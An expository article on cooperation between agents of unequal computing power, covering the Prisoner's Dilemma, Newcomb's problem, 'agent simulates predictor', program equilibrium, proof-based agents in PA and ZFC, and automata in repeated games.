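# Cooperation between a large and a small agent when the large one can simulate the small one's reasoning

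## The two agents, the games they play, and what it means to simulate someone

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses between moves and does better or worse depending on what others choose, such as a person, a company, or a computer program. Agents try to predict each other's moves. A program that has another program's code and enough computing power can do this in a way people cannot, by running that program's whole decision process to find out the other's move before making its own.

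Extra computing power helps the agent that has it in many games, but in some games where both sides gain from cooperating, it leaves both worse off. Roughly, an agent that already knows the other's move can no longer expect to influence that move by cooperating, so it takes the selfish option. The weaker agent can often foresee this without much computing power, and then it has no reason to cooperate either.

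### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Much of the work on this puzzle uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without any binding agreement and without seeing the other's choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the game these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
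| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the move that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's move. If the other player cooperates, defecting gives 4 and cooperating gives 3. If the other player defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defection is the best response either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing just its own move. This reasoning applies when the game is played once. If the players expect to meet again, they can punish a defection later, so defecting may no longer be the best choice.

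According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defecting requires each player to know only its own payoffs, not what the other will do. An agent that simulates the other player and then gives its best response will therefore defect whatever it finds. It learns only whether defecting will bring it 4 or 1.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a more realistic case. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning up the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to climate work, each gets 40,000 units, because it values the full $20,000 at 2 units per dollar. If both spend the money at home, each gets 30,000. If one spends at home while the other gives to climate work, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. These payoffs rank in the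 same order as those in the table, so each fund cleans its own streets, though both would prefer that they both give to climate work.

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in it if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone; otherwise it left the box empty. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. The argument for two-boxing is the same as the argument for defecting, because taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The argument for one-boxing rests on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the chooser makes, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 × p on average, and two-boxing brings $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). One-boxing has the higher average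 once p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor has to be only slightly better than chance. Philosophers have argued over the problem since Robert Nozick wrote about it in 1969, and both answers still have committed defenders.

The two puzzles are close relatives. Imagine two players, each of whom can give up a sure $1,000 in order to put $1,000,000 in the other's box. If both do so, each gets a million. If neither does, each gets a thousand. A player who keeps the thousand while the other gives it up gets $1,001,000, and the other gets nothing. These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, and when the two players' moves tend to match, the arguments for cooperating and defecting are the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists authors who think the puzzles differ in important ways.)

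In the usual version, the predictor is the more powerful party. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir Nesov, 2012) considers the reverse case, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the chooser has enough computing power to simulate a weak predictor. The chooser can find out what the predictor has decided, and then seems bound to take both boxes whatever that decision was. The predictor can work this out, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser gets $1,000, while a chooser without this power might have received $1 million.

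### Running a program and proving things about it

"Large" and "small" refer only to computing power, so the small agent may well be richer or have more at stake. The large agent can run the small agent's whole decision process. In full simulation, it runs that process to the end and learns the small agent's actual move before choosing its own. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and must give up some payoff to do so.

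To fully simulate the other agent, the large agent needs the other's code as well as enough computing power. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld remarked that a person may have a vague model of how someone else's brain works but cannot run it. A program, however, can run another program.

An agent can also learn a program's output without running it, by proving something about the code. Oesterheld gives the example of a program that loops ten times and then cooperates. If it looped ten billion times, a simulator would have to run every loop, but an agent that noticed that nothing in the loop affects the last line could prove in a few steps that the program cooperates. As Wei Dai observed in the discussion under Nesov's post, the record of a complete run is itself a proof of the program's output. Its length is proportional to the running time,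 so a proof need not be much longer than a run, and it can be far shorter.

An agent's resources limit how long a proof it can look for. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) models agents that search all proofs up to a fixed number of characters, called their proof budget. He counts characters rather than lines because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to hold. A small agent with a small budget may fail to learn that its opponent cooperates, even when a proof exists.

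Both methods can produce an unconditional statement about the other player, either "it cooperates" or "it defects". Nesov contrasts these with conditional statements such as "if I cooperate, it cooperates" and "if I defect, it defects". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that knows the other will cooperate gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If it knows only the two conditionals, it cooperates, because cooperating gets it 3 and defecting gets it 1.

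Conditional proofs can mislead an agent, as Nesov shows by writing Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code. In that code, any chooser gets $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes. But in ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, whatever its second half is. So if the chooser in fact takes both boxes, the statement "if it one-boxes, it gets nothing" is also true. A chooser that proved this statement first would compare nothing with $1,000 and take both boxes, which would make the statement true. Whether conditional reasoning leads an agent to the better outcome can therefore depend on the order in which it finds its proofs.

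Full simulation has a different weakness, which is that it never finishes if both players try it. If program A begins by running program B, and B begins by running A, then A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither program ever chooses a move. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give this regress as a reason for building agents that prove things about each other instead. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates.

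Besides the endless loop, another difficulty is that the players' rules may be satisfied by no pair of moves, or by more than one. If one player's rule is to copy the other's move and the other's rule is to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules, so even unlimited computing time would not produce an answer. If both players copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which one occurs.

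The regress need not arise when one agent is large and the other small. A small agent that starts to simulate the large one soon runs out of steps and has to choose by some other rule. The large agent has more steps, so it can simulate the small one's whole process, including the failed attempt and the final choice.

### Whether a small agent can predict a larger one

The forum post *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), which is mostly about how the weaker side in a conflict might defend itself against a more competent adversary, argues that prediction goes only one way. In the extreme case, the larger agent can easily predict everything the smaller one will do, including its reactions to being predicted. The larger agent then "contains" the smaller and can treat it like any other part of the environment. The post argues that the smaller agent cannot predict the larger one in return, because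 the larger agent's prediction of the smaller would then have to include the smaller one's prediction of the larger, and so on without end. It concludes that there must be at least one situation in which the smaller agent fails to predict the larger.

Nesov replied in the comments under *Diagonalization* that this follows only if one of the agents acts against the other's prediction. He compared the situation to the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it eventually stops or runs forever. No program can do this, because for any predictor one can write a program that uses the predictor to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The proof depends on this program, but many other programs don't act against predictions, and we can often prove that they stop. Similarly, agents with much less computing power may be able to predict an agent that doesn't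 try to defeat predictions.

Nesov also denied that two agents reasoning about each other must fall into a regress. One can write a Python program that prints a Java program, which in turn prints the original Python program, and neither is bigger than the other. This example refutes the original argument's assumption that one agent has to fit inside the other. It establishes somewhat less than Habryka's critics might want, because printing a program's text is very different from predicting its choices. Nesov's more useful point for a small agent is that it can reason about a large agent without running it, and can choose which facts to reason about. For example, a large agent may take a trillion steps to reach a move that the small agent could infer from one line of the large agent's code.

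Habryka accepted the correction and rewrote the passage. The revised version of *Diagonalization* limits the proof to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as rock, paper, scissors. If A predicts that B will play rock, A plays paper. But B predicts A equally well and plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong. Two players cannot both predict perfectly and act on their predictions, at least in a game like this one, where no pair of definite moves is stable.

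The Prisoner's Dilemma lies between that game and one of pure common interest. If the small agent can correctly predict that the large one will cooperate, both can get 3 instead of 1. But a large agent that sees the small one relying on this prediction can get 4 by defecting. If the large agent always plays its best response, it will defect, so a small agent that reasons soundly will never predict cooperation. The two can still predict each other correctly, but each will predict that the other defects.

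Nesov's reply allows that a small agent could predict cooperation from a large one, provided that the large agent does not exploit the prediction. The large agent's reasoning must also be short and simple enough for the small agent to follow. In the same exchange, Nesov wrote that in "agent simulates predictor" the bigger agent has to avoid "any sudden movements in its thoughts".

### Programs that read each other's code

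Game theorists have a standard way of studying agents that can inspect each other. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's code and then chooses a move. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player could do better by submitting a different program. Oesterheld told Filan that he regards this setup as a fairly literal model of what could happen when different parties deploy AI systems and publish the code.

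The simplest cooperative example is a program that compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard both described this program in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz gave the general definition. Tennenholtz then showed that in any game, not just the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs of this type can support every outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others combined to hold its payoff down.

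Comparing two files takes very little computing power, so even a very small agent could do it, but the comparison is too strict. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. An extra space has the same effect, as does writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against one another. They also note that a list of approved opponents helps only somewhat, because someone outside the program has to do all the reasoning about who belongs on it.

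A large and a small agent face a worse difficulty than a stray space. If each side inspects the agents' own decision processes, the texts will differ from the start, and two agents that check for exact copies will both defect, however willing both sides were to cooperate. Their owners could, in principle, avoid this by agreeing to submit the same few lines for both agents.

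## Why a full simulation can destroy cooperation

### The failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a small agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when it can show that its partner will cooperate too. It meets a large agent that runs the small agent's whole decision process and plays the best response to the resulting move. Each agent can read the other's code.

The small agent has far too few steps to simulate the large one, but it can read the large one's rule. Since defecting is the best response to either move, the small agent knows that the large one will defect whatever its simulation shows, so it defects as well. The large agent simulates this reasoning, finds that the small agent will defect, and defects. Each gets 1, when both could have gotten 3 by cooperating.

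Cooperation fails even though the simulation is accurate, the small agent's forecast is correct, and each move is the best response to the other. Simulating helps the large agent when the small agent cooperates without checking whom it faces, because the large agent then gets 4. The large agent does badly only against small agents that know it simulates them and know how it will use the result.

The problem is easier to see if we compare whole rules instead of single moves. A rule for the large agent names one move for when it sees cooperation and one for when it sees defection, so there are four possible rules. Suppose the small agent can work out which rule it faces and picks the move that gives it the better outcome.

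| Large agent's rule | Small agent's better move | Large agent gets | Small agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect (4 instead of 3) | 0 | 4 |
| Always defect | Defect (1 instead of 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the move it sees | Cooperate (3 instead of 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | Defect (4 instead of 0) | 0 | 4 |

The large agent does best by copying the small agent's move. But it will never adopt this rule if it plays its best response to the move it sees. When it sees cooperation, copying earns it one point less than defecting, and it has no reason to give up that point if the small agent's move is already settled. Because it decides each case separately, it always defects and gets a payoff of 1.

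Full simulation gives the large agent an unconditional fact, either "the small agent cooperates" or "the small agent defects". But the small agent's move depends on the large agent's rule, as the second column of the table shows. The result of a single run does not show this dependence, so a large agent that reasons only from the result treats the move as something it could not have affected.

### Holding the other player's move fixed

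A full simulation does harm when the large agent had a reason to cooperate and loses that reason by learning the small agent's move. Many large agents would defect even without the simulation, because defecting gives them a better outcome whichever move the small agent makes, so simulating it doesn't change what they do.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case where such a reason exists. Two identical programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each knows that the other is identical. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act would cause, so it assigns the other program's cooperation a probability p that doesn't depend on its own choice. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperating then brings 3p on average and defecting brings 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, so defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is. But identical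 programs give identical outputs, so each program gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, the mistake is to use the same p in both sums. Neither program's move causes the other's, but the two moves are logically connected, and the calculation leaves out that connection. Cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the moves match more than two-thirds of the time. If they match 90% of the time, for example, cooperating yields 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning and hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy of oneself.

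Full simulation sets p, the large agent's probability that the small agent will cooperate, to either 1 or 0. If the large agent is a causal reasoner, it already treated p as fixed, so it still defects. If it let p vary with its own move, it had a reason to cooperate before the simulation. It loses that reason afterwards, because a probability of 1 or 0 stays the same whatever the agent supposes about its own choice.

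*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives grounds for thinking that knowing the other player's move need not destroy cooperation. Under the paper's theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would be best, and imagines everything that depends on the procedure changing along with the output. In the paper's example, an agent called Fiona faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. She expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so she takes one box. She also knows that she will do this, which makes her 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She still leaves the extra $1,000, because when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her procedure giving a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty.

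The paper compares the argument for two-boxing to a mistake about a calculator. A working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048. It is incoherent to suppose that it shows 3159 while still assuming that it works and that the sum is 7336. The paper argues that it is likewise incoherent to imagine an agent choosing differently while an accurate prediction of that choice stays the same. Causal decision theorists would answer that nothing the agent does now can alter a past prediction. The paper replies that every method of imagining alternatives has its own version of the dominance argument, that one option is better whatever happens, so dominance can't settle which method is right.

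If Fiona's reasoning is sound, learning the other player's move harms only an agent that holds that move fixed while it compares its own options. But Fiona has an advantage, because her model of the situation already includes a link between her decision procedure and the prediction. A program that has only some code and a way to prove things about it must find such a link itself, and a large program may find the prediction before the link.

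### Agent simulates predictor

The same failure occurs in Newcomb's problem. This is expected if David Lewis (1979) was right that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In April 2010, Gary Drescher reduced the two-sided puzzle to a one-sided version, "agent simulates predictor", and credited Wei Dai and others with earlier examples in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Vladimir Slepnev published the problem with a formal model in 2011.

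Here the chooser is the large agent and the predictor is the small one. Drescher assumed that the predictor relies on a general understanding of the chooser's decision theory and computing power, without running the chooser. The chooser can fully simulate the predictor, and it follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

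A UDT agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It seems that it should do so even if both boxes were transparent, because it chooses its policy as if it had not yet looked. But the versions of UDT in question set aside only what the agent observes, and the result of a simulation is something the agent deduces. Once it has deduced the prediction by simulating the predictor, it assigns that prediction a probability of 1, and two-boxing then yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. The predictor can work this out without running a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

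The predictor forecasts two-boxing, the chooser's simulation correctly shows this forecast, and the chooser takes both boxes. This outcome is consistent, although some readers have thought the problem contradictory because the predictor seems to respond to the chooser in one half of the argument and to ignore it in the other.

The predictor forecasts two-boxing because it knows that this chooser will simulate it and then act on the result. A chooser with a different rule could receive a different forecast. This answers another objection, that the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" painted on it and the chooser is just unlucky. A rock would give every chooser the same forecast.

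*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts. A chooser that knows this has to allow that it may be the simulated copy. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even a chooser that considers only the effects of its choice has a reason to take one box. Drescher's chooser lacks this reason because the predictor in his case does not simulate it.

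### Slepnev's proof

Slepnev modeled both players as programs that search for proofs. The chooser searches all proofs up to length M and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor searches all proofs up to a much shorter length, N, and fills the box or leaves it empty depending on what it can prove about the chooser. The predictor also assumes, as an axiom the chooser lacks, that the chooser's proof system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction.

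With this axiom, the predictor can conclude that the chooser must take both boxes. Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The chooser can simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the box holds X, and therefore proofs that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + $1,000. To take one box, it would also need a proof that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000. If it acted on that proof, its proof system would imply two different payoffs for one-boxing, a contradiction that the axiom rules out.

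This argument doesn't require the predictor to know X. The predictor proves that the chooser will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty, so the chooser gets $1,000.

### The model with two systems of axioms

Slepnev's model doesn't show what would happen if the players traded places. A contributor called orthonormal worked out both arrangements in two posts on the *Agent Simulates Predictor* page of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared.

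The model uses two standard systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode the steps of a program, PA can also prove facts about what programs do. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC, is the usual foundation for mathematics. ZFC proves everything about whole numbers that PA proves, and also proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about whole numbers is true. PA can't prove this about itself, because by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency.

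The argument rests on one lemma. Take a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that the program stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

*The program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1.*

One direction holds because ZFC knows that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the program returns 1, it does. For the other direction, suppose that the program returns 1. It stops after finitely many steps, so PA can prove the result by writing out the whole run. ZFC doesn't have to write out the run itself. It only has to prove that PA could, and this takes a proof about as long as the number N written in digits. (PA's own proof may be much longer than the run, because it has to keep recording the contents of the program's memory, but nothing in the argument depends on its length.)

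In the arrangement that fails, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit. If it finds a proof that the chooser will take one box, it fills the opaque box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. The chooser searches all the proofs of PA for one showing that some action leads to $1,001,000. If there is none, it searches again for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. No real program could search an endless list and report that it had found nothing, so the chooser has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed.

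The order of the search keeps the chooser from being misled by worthless proofs about an action that it doesn't take. Suppose PA proved that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The chooser would find this proof on its first pass and take one box. Since PA is sound, the chooser would then receive $1,001,000, but the rules don't allow a single box to pay that much. So PA has no such proof. By the same reasoning, the chooser actually receives any payoff that it acts on.

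There are now two possibilities for the box:

- If the predictor fills it, PA can prove this by writing out the predictor's run. PA then proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and the chooser takes both boxes on its first pass.
- If the predictor leaves it empty, PA can prove this too. Nothing turns up on the passes for $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. On the next pass the chooser finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000, and takes both boxes.

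The chooser takes both boxes in either case. With the lemma, this whole argument has a short proof in ZFC, well within the predictor's limit. The predictor therefore proves that the chooser will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque one empty.

### When the chooser trusts the predictor

Suppose the players swap proof systems. The predictor now searches all PA proofs, and the chooser searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit, still looking for the highest payoff first. If the chooser finds no proof, it takes both boxes.

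The chooser can no longer follow the predictor's search to its end, but it can apply the lemma to itself because it is a program that stops within a known time. There is a short proof in ZFC that the chooser takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the chooser takes one box. So the chooser has proved, within its limit, that the box is full if and only if it takes that box alone.

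Therefore, one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, the chooser will find no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box. The chooser's run is finite, so PA can prove that it takes one box, and the predictor fills the box.

| | Chooser simulates predictor | Chooser trusts predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor searches** | ZFC proofs up to a limit | all PA proofs |
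| **Chooser searches** | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a limit |
| **Chooser proves that** | the box is empty | the box is full if and only if it one-boxes |
| **Chooser takes** | both boxes | one box |
| **Chooser gets** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The chooser that can search less ends up a thousand times richer, but the swap also gives it stronger axioms, and the derivation suggests that it needs both changes. With only PA, the chooser could not prove that the predictor's proofs about it are true. With ZFC and no length limit, it could eventually establish what is in the box, and it might then reason from that fact instead of from the link between the box and its choice.

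Both results also hold when each player has an oracle, instead of one having an oracle and the other a length limit. In this version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, one player can find out whatever ZFC proves. The other has PA plus every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have property P", where a program can check P for any given number. "This program never stops" is a statement of that form, so these extra axioms amount to the answers of a halting oracle. This player also has a more powerful oracle for finding out what follows from its axioms. The lemma still holds, so the chooser with the more powerful oracle gets $1,000, and the chooser with the stronger axioms, ZFC, gets $1,000,000.

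### Whether the chooser is right to doubt the predictor

In both formal models of the failure, the chooser's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, which could be a defense of two-boxing. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a predictor that relied on one might fill the box or leave it empty regardless of what the chooser does. A chooser that can't rule this out has no guarantee that taking one box will pay.

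Giving each player an axiom that the other's system is consistent can't repair this. If the chooser's system contained a contradiction, the predictor could eventually verify this, which would contradict the predictor's own axiom. So if the predictor's system is consistent, the chooser's must be too. The chooser can follow this argument, and since it has an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent, it can prove that its own system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so at least one player must lack the axiom about the other.

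Still, the lack of a guarantee is a weak reason for taking both boxes. Suppose the chooser assigns probability r to the prediction matching its choice, and thinks that otherwise the contents of the box are unrelated to its choice. Taking one box gains it $999,000 in the first case and costs it $1,000 in the second, so one-boxing is better on average whenever r is above 1 in 1,000.

The choosers in these models can't make this calculation because they act only on what they can prove and can't weigh probabilities. But an agent that can weigh probabilities, and is nearly sure that a sound predictor would foresee its one-boxing, may treat two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. The box might then be full even though the agent takes both, so two-boxing looks attractive again. One proposed algorithm for the problem, which uses probabilities to reason about mathematical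 facts, may make this error, and its author had no proof that it doesn't.

In the ZFC and PA model, PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and does not prove that it leads to $1,000,000. This also suggests that the chooser isn't acting out of caution, since we would expect PA to leave the value of one-boxing open if the cause were ignorance about the predictor. The proof of $0 is valid because the box is empty, but the box is empty because the chooser is a program that acts on proofs of this kind.

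### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well on every problem, since a problem could reward only agents that choose by alphabetical order. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asked whether Drescher's problem has the same defect. The usual defense of Newcomb's problem, which Leong takes from *Functional Decision Theory*, is that the prediction depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it reaches the choice. This defense doesn't seem to work for a weak predictor. If two agents both take one box, one after a short line of reasoning and the other after a trillion steps, the predictor can foresee the quick choice but may fail to foresee the slow one. The same choice can therefore bring $1,000,000 or nothing.

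Some people make a stricter form of the objection by defining a decision problem as a function from strategies to outcomes, where a strategy specifies what an agent will do in each situation. A predictor may then respond to the agent's strategy, but not to the reasoning that produced it. By this definition, "agent simulates predictor" isn't a properly posed problem.

Slepnev partly agreed with Leong in his reply. He had defined three classes of fair problem for UDT, which he considered essentially equivalent: single-player games that unfold in stages, programs that can consult a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic (the logic of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs). "Agent simulates predictor" fits none of them. He had found no class of fair problems consisting of ordinary programs without oracles, and he regarded the question as open.

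Another reply in the same discussion was that the problem becomes fair if it is repeated many times and the predictor can study all the earlier rounds. If a chooser keeps taking one box, the predictor will eventually expect this, whatever the chooser's code looks like, so only the chooser's policy matters. This helps less when the chooser faces the problem only once.

The comparison with the alphabet is probably too harsh. An agent that wants money can win the alphabet game only if it stops choosing by how much money each option brings. The weak predictor doesn't reward any particular way of thinking. It can't follow long computations, but a large chooser can decide with a short one. It could decide without simulating the predictor, or simulate it and ignore the result.

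A designer can write this restraint into a chooser by hand. It is harder to find a general theory that produces the restraint whenever it is needed. UDT as Slepnev had formalized it had no way to stop thinking early. Even if the agent had proved that long searches end badly, it would still have taken the action with the highest proven payoff. The proposed remedies therefore change how an agent uses what it finds out. One is the diagonal step, a rule by which the agent acts against any prediction of a specified kind that it finds. Another is policy selection, in which the agent thinks only a little before deciding how it will use the results of later thought.

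Leong suspected that a theory that does well on this problem would have to do worse on others. Another participant disagreed, arguing that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. That seems correct, but the weak predictor has to be able to follow how the agent identifies the problem as well as how it chooses, so the agent would have to identify the problem quickly.

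One participant traced Drescher's problem to a bargaining game that Soares and Fallenstein also discuss. A person and a UDT agent that can simulate the person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person expects the agent to foresee any number and adapt to it, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1 to avoid getting nothing.

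*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a smaller version of this game, with numbers from 0 to 3, as similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Commenters objected that it is closer to Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather swerve than crash. In Chicken and in the bargaining game, the best response to a player who won't give way is to give way, so a large agent that simulates the small one ends up leaving it most of the money, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best response to defection is to defect, and both agents lose.

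## What a small agent gains and loses by being simulated

### The small agent as first mover

In the bargaining game, the person got $9 and the agent that could simulate them got $1, even though the agent was the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit the game to Slepnev, find this result uncomfortable and suggest that the person has something like a first-mover advantage.

A first mover is a player whose move is fixed and known before the other player chooses. The two players write their numbers at the same time, but the person is in effect the first mover, because the large agent already knows the person's number from its simulation and can only adapt to it. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* observed that the outcome would be the same if the person showed the number and left the room.

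If the person writes n, the large agent does best by writing 10 − n, because a higher number takes the sum above 10 and a lower one leaves money unclaimed. The person therefore decides how to split the $10. The highest safe choice is 9, since the large agent gains a dollar by writing 1. If the person wrote 10, the large agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0, the only number that lets the person collect.

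Without the simulation, the person wouldn't have this control. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is a Nash equilibrium, so there are eleven stable ways to divide the money. Two players who can't predict each other might settle on 5 each, or they might both ask for too much and get nothing.

The person only needs to know that the large agent will predict the number and play its best response, not how it computes anything. Some commenters objected that the person had merely made a move, not a commitment. Another replied that working out the best number when facing a perfect predictor has the same effect as a binding commitment, because the predictor stops treating the other numbers as possible. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued long before that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up options. In Chicken, any intelligent driver loses to a car with a rock on its gas pedal, because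 the driver can see that the other car won't swerve.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose the large agent predicts the number correctly with probability q and otherwise writes 5. Writing 5 gets the person $5 for certain. Writing 9 gets them $9 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, which averages $9q. Writing 9 is therefore better when q is above 5/9, or about 56%.

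The person's advantage disappears if the large agent doesn't adapt. If it had settled on 5 in advance and the person knew this, the person would write 5 too. Each player therefore wants to settle on a number first, which can lead to a race to commit.

Moving first is worth much less in some other games. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the large agent defects whatever the small one does, so both still get 1. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The first mover always loses, because the other player sees their choice and can pick the winning side.

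### Choosing a machine for repeated play

The small agent's position in the Prisoner's Dilemma improves greatly if the two play it many times, because it can then make its later moves depend on what the large agent does now. The best-known rule for doing this, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A large agent that simulates this rule finds that steady cooperation brings 3 per round, steady defection brings 1 in the long run, and alternating between the two brings 2, so its best response is to cooperate. Full simulation supports cooperation here because it shows the large agent how the small one will react to each thing it might do, which a single predicted move would not show.

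Most strategies for a long game are far too complicated for any real player to use. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman considers a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Writing down the number of strategies available to one player would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Game theorists therefore often model a limited player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

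In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet studied a repeated game between an automaton and a player with no limits. They assumed that the automaton is connected, meaning that from any of its states, some series of moves by the other player can bring it to any other state. The unlimited player can therefore experiment without doing permanent damage, learn how the automaton works, and play the best response from then on. Payoffs in this model are long-run averages, so a finite period of learning does not lower them, and the same strategy is dominant, meaning that it is best against every connected automaton.

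This can hurt the unlimited player. The player who chooses the machine knows that the opponent will learn it and adapt, so they can choose one that makes the opponent's best response good for themselves. Gilboa and Samet, in a paper subtitled *The Tyranny of the Weak*, describe this as a way for the weaker player to "blackmail" the stronger one.

To see how much the small agent can gain, suppose its machine cooperates in a share p of the rounds, requires the large agent to cooperate in all of them, and punishes any lapse by defecting for a while. A large agent that complies gets 3 when the machine cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 3p. The small agent averages 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. The large agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so it will accept these terms only if 3p > 1, that is, if p > 1/3. With p = 0.4, the large agent gets 1.2 per round and the small one gets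 3.6.

The punishment also has to be long enough to make lapses unprofitable. Suppose a machine repeats a cycle of defecting for three rounds and cooperating for two. If the large agent defects in any of these five rounds, the machine defects for the next six and then restarts the cycle. This machine has eleven states and is connected. During the punishment, the large agent gets 1 per round by defecting too. The table shows the large agent's average payoff if it always lapses at the same point in the cycle, averaged over the rounds from the start of the cycle to the end of the punishment.

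| Large agent defects in | Total payoff | Rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Round 2 | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Round 3 | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Round 4 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Round 5 | 13 | 11 | 1.18 |
| No round | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |

Occasional lapses don't help the large agent, because they mix cycles that average 1.2 with others that average less. The order of the moves matters too. If the machine cooperated in the first two rounds of the cycle, the large agent could get 3 and then 4, accept six rounds of punishment, and average 13/8, or about 1.6. The punishment would then have to last 24 rounds to make compliance strictly better.

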